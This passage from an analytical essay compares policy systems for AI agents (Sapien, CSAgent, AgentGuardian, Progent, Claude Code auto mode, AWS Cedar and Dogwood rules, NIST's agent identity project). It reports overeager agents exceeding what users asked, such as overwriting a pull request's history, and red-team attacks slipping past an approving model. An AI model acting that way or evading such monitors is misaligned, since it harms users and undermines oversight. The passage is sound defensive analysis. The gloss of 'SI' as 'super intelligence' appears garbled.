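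Sapien's generator also outputs reasons for each policy, but Sapien gives them to the agent to help it plan calls that the policy allows. A person could read them too, but checking them against a sequence of calls and several Python functions is much harder than comparing a sentence with three patterns.

A simple calculation supports Sapien. Reading the policies for 50 tasks a day, at two minutes each, would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is probably more than many of the tasks are worth. Most people also couldn't judge a Python function however long they looked at it.

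But these results don't show that generated policies need no human review. A reviewer could catch a mistake like the payment rule with no limit on the recipient. *Environment Steering* (2026) is more cautious about its own system, in which a model writes policies about where an agent's data may go. The researchers corrected the policies for ten tasks by hand, used some of them as examples for the model, and checked the generated policies against the tasks. The paper still warns that some generated policies may be too strict and others too permissive.

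An organization could also audit a sample of the generated policies. Reviewing 50 a week wouldn't stop a bad policy in time, but it would show how often the generator makes mistakes and what kind it makes. Sapien's tests come close to such an audit for attacks, but they cover only benchmark tasks.

### CSAgent: policies prepared in advance

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, object to generating policies while the user waits. They had a model generate policies for the same function several times, at the setting that should make its output least random. On a scale where 1 means identical, the policies had an average similarity of only 0.76. They were more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60). These differences are a reason for concern, but they don't prove that the policies would lead to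 wrong decisions, because policies that look different can allow the same calls. A solver could have checked whether these policies did.

Their system, CSAgent, prepares policies while developers are still building an application, much as Google writes Android's SELinux policy before anyone buys the phone. It protects agents that operate a computer through commands, programming interfaces or the screen. The difficulty is that the right rule depends on what the user wants. For each risky function, a model therefore predicts the purposes a user might have and writes a policy for each. Deleting a file has at least three:

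| Purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The user mentioned the file, and the system doesn't need it |
| Tidy up many files | The files are duplicates or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, another model picks the matching purposes from the list, and code checks the conditions. A model still interprets the request, but it can only choose among policies that developers have had time to review. All users share the same policies, so correcting a policy once corrects it for everyone. If no purpose fits, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to plan again.

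Gong and colleagues report that, on average, CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to the running time and reduced the number of completed tasks by 9.33%. Attack success rates were 1.97%, 0.11% and 1.21% on the three benchmarks, but 7.86% on AgentDojo's travel tasks. The 99.36% figure is based on the geometric mean of the three benchmark rates, which gives more weight to small values and comes to 0.64%, while their ordinary average is 1.1%.

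CSAgent also interfered with legitimate work. When AgentDojo's agents were under attack, CSAgent reduced the share of tasks they completed from 53.8% to 35.5%. In the Slack tasks, completion fell from 64.8% to 18.1%. Many of these tasks depend on information from emails or web pages, which Gong and colleagues had classed as untrusted. The researchers also ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have intervened. Still, CSAgent, like Conseca and Progent, had trouble with tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads.

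CSAgent's applications needed between 13 and 150 policies each on average. A developer can manage to read that many, but a missing purpose is hard to spot in a long list.

ActGov, which Zhang and colleagues compared with Progent, shows that rules prepared in advance can fit new tasks badly. A model drafts the rules from sample tasks and attacks, a solver checks them against fixed security requirements, and administrators review them. With rules prepared on the AgentDyn benchmark, the agent completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, far more than with Progent. With rules prepared on AgentDojo, it completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, though no attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had given the AgentDojo rules more checking than any Sapien policy gets, but this didn't help with tasks the rules weren't written for.

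### AgentGuardian: policies learned from behaviour

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's policy from a trial period in which people use the agent normally. It records the tool calls, groups similar ones and turns each group into a rule about attributes, such as the time of day and the form of the input. It also records the order of the calls and blocks any order that didn't occur in the trial. Like audit2allow, it relies on nobody having misbehaved during the recording.

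Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, it learned from 60 normal requests and was then tested on 40 new ones and ten that were malicious or misleading. It caught 18 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly rejected eight of the 80 good ones. It also stopped six other normal runs in which the agent had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. That is a real benefit, since these mistakes happened without an attacker. But 20 bad requests are very few, and some were easy to recognize, such as one containing an email address with two @ signs.

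One of the published policies lets the research assistant read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the log. A researcher who needed a report at nine in the evening wouldn't get it. The same policy restricts the files with this pattern:

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

Abaev and colleagues say that the pattern limits the agent to text files in the folders "Cars" and "AI", and in "AI" to files whose names begin with "ai" and end with "2025". But the vertical bars separate three alternatives, and the last one, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces, so the pattern also accepts `./payroll/salaries.txt`. The policy looks specific, but their explanation describes only its intended effect.

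More data helps to some extent. With ten sample requests, AgentGuardian produced a pattern for another tool that accepted any text, while 60 samples gave a much narrower one. But Abaev and colleagues concede that no such pattern can reliably tell harmless instructions from hostile ones in free text. AgentGuardian would probably also block any new kind of request to a general-purpose agent.

### Fixed rules above generated ones

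Progent also lets an organization set fixed prohibitions that override the generated policies, much like Android's `neverallow` rules. For example, it could forbid all its agents from sending money abroad, whatever the task.

Progent's general permissions take precedence in the same way. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for all tasks so that agents could gather information. This means the generator doesn't have to predict which files an agent will need. But if a hospital gave its agents the same general permission for patients' letters, an agent assigned only to book a meeting room could read them too.

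## Approval prompts and policy products for deployed agents

The simplest way to learn whether a user wants an agent to do something is to ask. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, originally showed the user a permission prompt by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The user decided about each tool call as it came up, so nobody had to write a policy or guess what the user would want.

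Users approve 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do read some things. But they probably reject a plan because it's a poor way to do the job, which has little to do with security.

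### How allow rules accumulate

Users can also answer in advance by writing an allow rule, which lets the agent run commands of a certain form without asking. A developer who has approved the same Python test ten times might add this one:

```
Bash(python:*)
```

The rule covers every command that starts with "python". A Python program can do nearly anything the developer's account can do, so the rule allows far more than running the test, much like the wildcards in AWS policies.

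In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like the one for Python, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

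As with the server permissions that Shen and colleagues studied, users have little reason to notice an overly broad allow rule until the agent does something harmful.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic also tested how well people review approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions.

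| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89.0%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%, so human review would have added very little.

The testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only part of their poor result. Many may not have read the prompts at all, like the participants in the AppArmor test who clicked "Allow" as fast as they could.

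The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people pay more attention. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the comparison leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. Still, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse the result.

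Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who kept the prompts may have been doing different work.

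### What the approving model sees

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the first release of auto mode, a research preview. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic wrote that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week, and it would notify the administrators of large organizations before changing those organizations' default. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

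Most of the agent's actions in auto mode never reach the approving model. Claude Code automatically allows file edits inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo later, and tools that only read or search. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but Claude Code sets aside very broad ones, such as the rule for Python. The model judges the rest, including shell commands and requests to websites.

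It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, because they may contain injected instructions. The generators in Conseca and Sapien are isolated in a similar way. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about text that looks like an attack.

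Because of this isolation, the approving model can't always check where the agent got a value. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer, and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The information the model gets doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. A Sapien policy could check this, because Sapien stores earlier results in variables. Anthropic tried showing its model the results and the agent's messages, but the model then missed more harmful actions. When it was shown only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

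The policy is a set of instructions in English. Anthropic wrote more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data elsewhere. Users can change these rules, add exceptions and list the servers and services they trust. As with Android, one company's experts write most of the policy. But here the decision point is a language model, so a solver can't prove anything about what the policy allows.

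If the model blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, as Sapien does, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the refusal. Claude Code asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

### Errors in both directions

The approving model works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and blocks anything doubtful. The second takes longer and reconsiders only what the first has blocked. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

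| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 invented attempts |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" means the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

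In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a program), and the model treated this as permission for the agent to overwrite the change history on the server.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode, focuses on such cases, using tasks where the user's aim is clear but the target or extent of the change isn't. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* puts the miss rate at 81% across 128 scenarios and reports that many of the risky changes never reached the approving model.

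The published miss rates include 11% for obviously dangerous commands, 17% for real overeager actions and 81% for deliberately ambiguous tasks. These rates are consistent with each other because the test cases differ so much in difficulty. None of them measures how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful.

Anthropic has changed the model's instructions since the early tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the approving model more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version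 had caught.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and the results, as with Progent, depended heavily on the agent's own resistance. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but their average success rate with no approval was 0.09%, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI's approving model, Auto-review, made more difference, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, so its rate may have changed.

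Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% figure. A person who knows the system and expects one important command may well do better than a tester in the middle of a long session, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

### From a sentence to a Cedar rule

A bank whose agents serve customers may want fixed rules that it can show to an auditor. AWS offers such rules through Policy, a feature of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS released a preview of Policy in December 2025, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March.

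Suppose an administrator types that only users with the role "refund-agent" may process refunds, and only below $200. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* shows the corresponding rule in Cedar, Amazon's policy language. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == "process_refund", resource)
when { principal.role == "refund-agent"
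       && context.input.amount < 200 };
```

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how the sentence becomes a rule. A language model writes a draft. A program builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools, and Cedar's validator checks the draft against it. Cedar's analyser then looks for rules that always allow an action, never allow it, or contain impossible conditions. For example, a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never allow anything. The model uses the results to correct its draft.

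These checks would not catch a draft with 2,000 in place of 200, because that rule is valid and allows some refunds and refuses others. Somebody has to compare the draft with the sentence it was generated from. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, a reference page from the preview period, tells customers to review generated policies and test them in a mode that only logs decisions. The service deletes drafts after seven days unless the customer turns them into policies.

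When the administrator attaches the rule to a gateway, the analyser checks it against the existing rules. It would flag the new permission, for example, if an existing prohibition on all refunds below $500 made it useless. By default, the administrator cannot add a flagged rule, but AWS offers a setting that ignores all the analyser's findings.

The gateway is the enforcement point. When the agent tries to refund $150, the gateway intercepts the call and Cedar evaluates it. The role comes from the user's login token, a signed credential that the model can't alter, and the amount comes from the tool call, which the model wrote. Cedar allows this refund but would refuse one of $250, regardless of any injected instructions.

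But the rule doesn't check whether the customer is owed $150. It also doesn't track earlier refunds, so a hijacked agent could issue 100 refunds of $199 each, for a total of $19,900.

### Rules about earlier actions

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes it as a policy language whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions. A rule could cap total refunds over the past hour, or require a supervisor to approve a particular charge. Unlike a Sapien policy, a Dogwood rule applies to every task until somebody changes it.

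AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples in which a model splits a bank's written rules into single requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood can't enforce. Dogwood can't enforce "Act in the customer's best interest" because that isn't a condition on any tool call, and it can't enforce a ban on weekend transfers because it has no calendar. Setting these requirements aside is valuable because a model that tried to translate them might produce a valid rule that does something else.

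One of the bank's rules forbids the agent to start a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. In simplified form, AWS's translation is:

```
permit initiate_transfer
when verify_identity succeeded for this account
     in the past 15 minutes
```

The rule expresses the sentence's prohibition as a permission. This makes no difference at first, because AgentCore refuses any request that no rule permits. But if the bank adds a second permission that lets customers move up to $100 between their own accounts, an unverified caller could move $100, because either permission is enough. The two permissions don't contradict each other, so a search for conflicts would probably not find the problem. A `forbid` rule with an exception for verified callers would still block the unverified caller. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy listed this error, in which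 a prohibition becomes only a default refusal, among those that a policy checker misses.

Another rule limits the agent to three attempted refunds per account per hour. AWS says a refused attempt counts toward the limit, because the translation counts requests rather than results. But AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines a request event as one recorded "for each authorized request" and lists refused requests under errors. If "authorized" means "allowed", refused attempts don't count. A compliance officer checking the rule against the sentence it translates would need to know whether they do.

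These limits also apply only within one session. AWS warns that they guide cooperative callers but are not a security control against a determined one. A hospital or bank that needs a firm daily limit would have to enforce it in the payment system.

AWS returns each rule next to the sentence it came from, and writes that judging whether the rule matches what its author meant "stays with the person who owns the document". That person can probably read the refund rule in Cedar. The Dogwood rule for a cap on transfers uses variables, a sum and a separate notation for points in time, so the owner of the bank's written rules will often need a programmer to explain it.

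### One gateway for many tools

The most expensive part of adopting XACML was rebuilding each program to consult a decision point. Companies can avoid much of this expense with agents, because agents increasingly call tools through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. A company whose agents use 40 tools can put one gateway in front of them all without changing any of them. The interface also supplies a machine-readable list of each tool's name and arguments, and AWS builds the schema from that list. Under XACML, somebody had to write the equivalent information for each program.

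The gateway still checks only the calls that pass through it. An agent running under an employee's account on their laptop can open files and programs directly.

The policy check also has only a few attributes to work with. Suppose a nurse asks an agent to open a patient's record, and the tool takes one argument, the patient's number. The login token could contain the nurse's ward, but nothing in the call gives the patient's ward, so Cedar can't evaluate the hospital's ward rule. If a developer adds the patient's ward as a second argument, the model supplies its value and might get it wrong. The hospital could have the tool look up the ward and enforce the rule itself, but then the access rule is back inside the program. Checking the nurse's shift is also difficult, because a token issued in the evening may still be valid after the nurse has gone home.

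Who should own the rules also remains unsettled. AWS wants security and compliance teams to write them without involving the agent's developers. Sandia had hoped for something similar, but IT staff took over because the process was too cumbersome. Drafting rules in plain language removes part of that obstacle. In Claude Code, by contrast, each developer writes their own allow rules unless an administrator sets rules for the whole company. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, set rules for all 550 employees, partly to stop depending on manually maintained lists.

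AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the service logs every decision, so an administrator can investigate a refusal later. But the gateway hides tools that the rules would never allow, so the agent can't try them or explain why it can't use them. It might tell a customer that it has no way to make a refund, when in fact a policy forbids it.

Most of the evidence of adoption comes from the sellers. In its announcement of the preview, AWS names the PGA Tour, Workday and Grupo Elfa as AgentCore users, but they used it to write articles, analyse finances and monitor agents, not to enforce policies. AWS also reports two million downloads of AgentCore's developer kit, but that figure doesn't show how many customers enforce a policy. Anthropic names Adobe, Nuro and Gusto as users of auto mode. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal, so auto mode intervenes in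 real work, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those refusals were correct.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, the NIST laboratory that wrote the practice guide on attribute-based access control published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Bill Fisher, who led the earlier project, co-wrote the paper.

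The paper consists largely of questions for the public. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and whether policies can change as the agent gains access to new tools. They also ask who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. A nurse might be allowed to see each of three lists but not the pattern that appears when an agent merges them.

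The laboratory is considering standards including the Model Context Protocol, OAuth and Next Generation Access Control, the attribute-based standard that stores a policy as a graph. XACML isn't on the list. The first stage covers agents inside a company, not external agents from untrusted sources. Starting within a company is more promising than the earlier programme's aim of sharing between organizations, where agreement on attributes was hardest.

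In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described what NIST had learned from public comments and discussions with companies. People give agents their own passwords, so no one can tell from a log whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents access keys that never expire. Companies grant broad roles that agents can explore much faster than an employee could. NIST also warns that frequent approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this to attacks that flood someone's phone with login requests until they accept one. NIST acknowledges that nearly all of these problems are older than AI agents.

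A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. The laboratory has published an overview of the responses, but in November its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI.) The project plans to produce a practice guide with an example system built from commercial products. NIST drafted the same kind of guide twice for attribute-based access control and never finished it.
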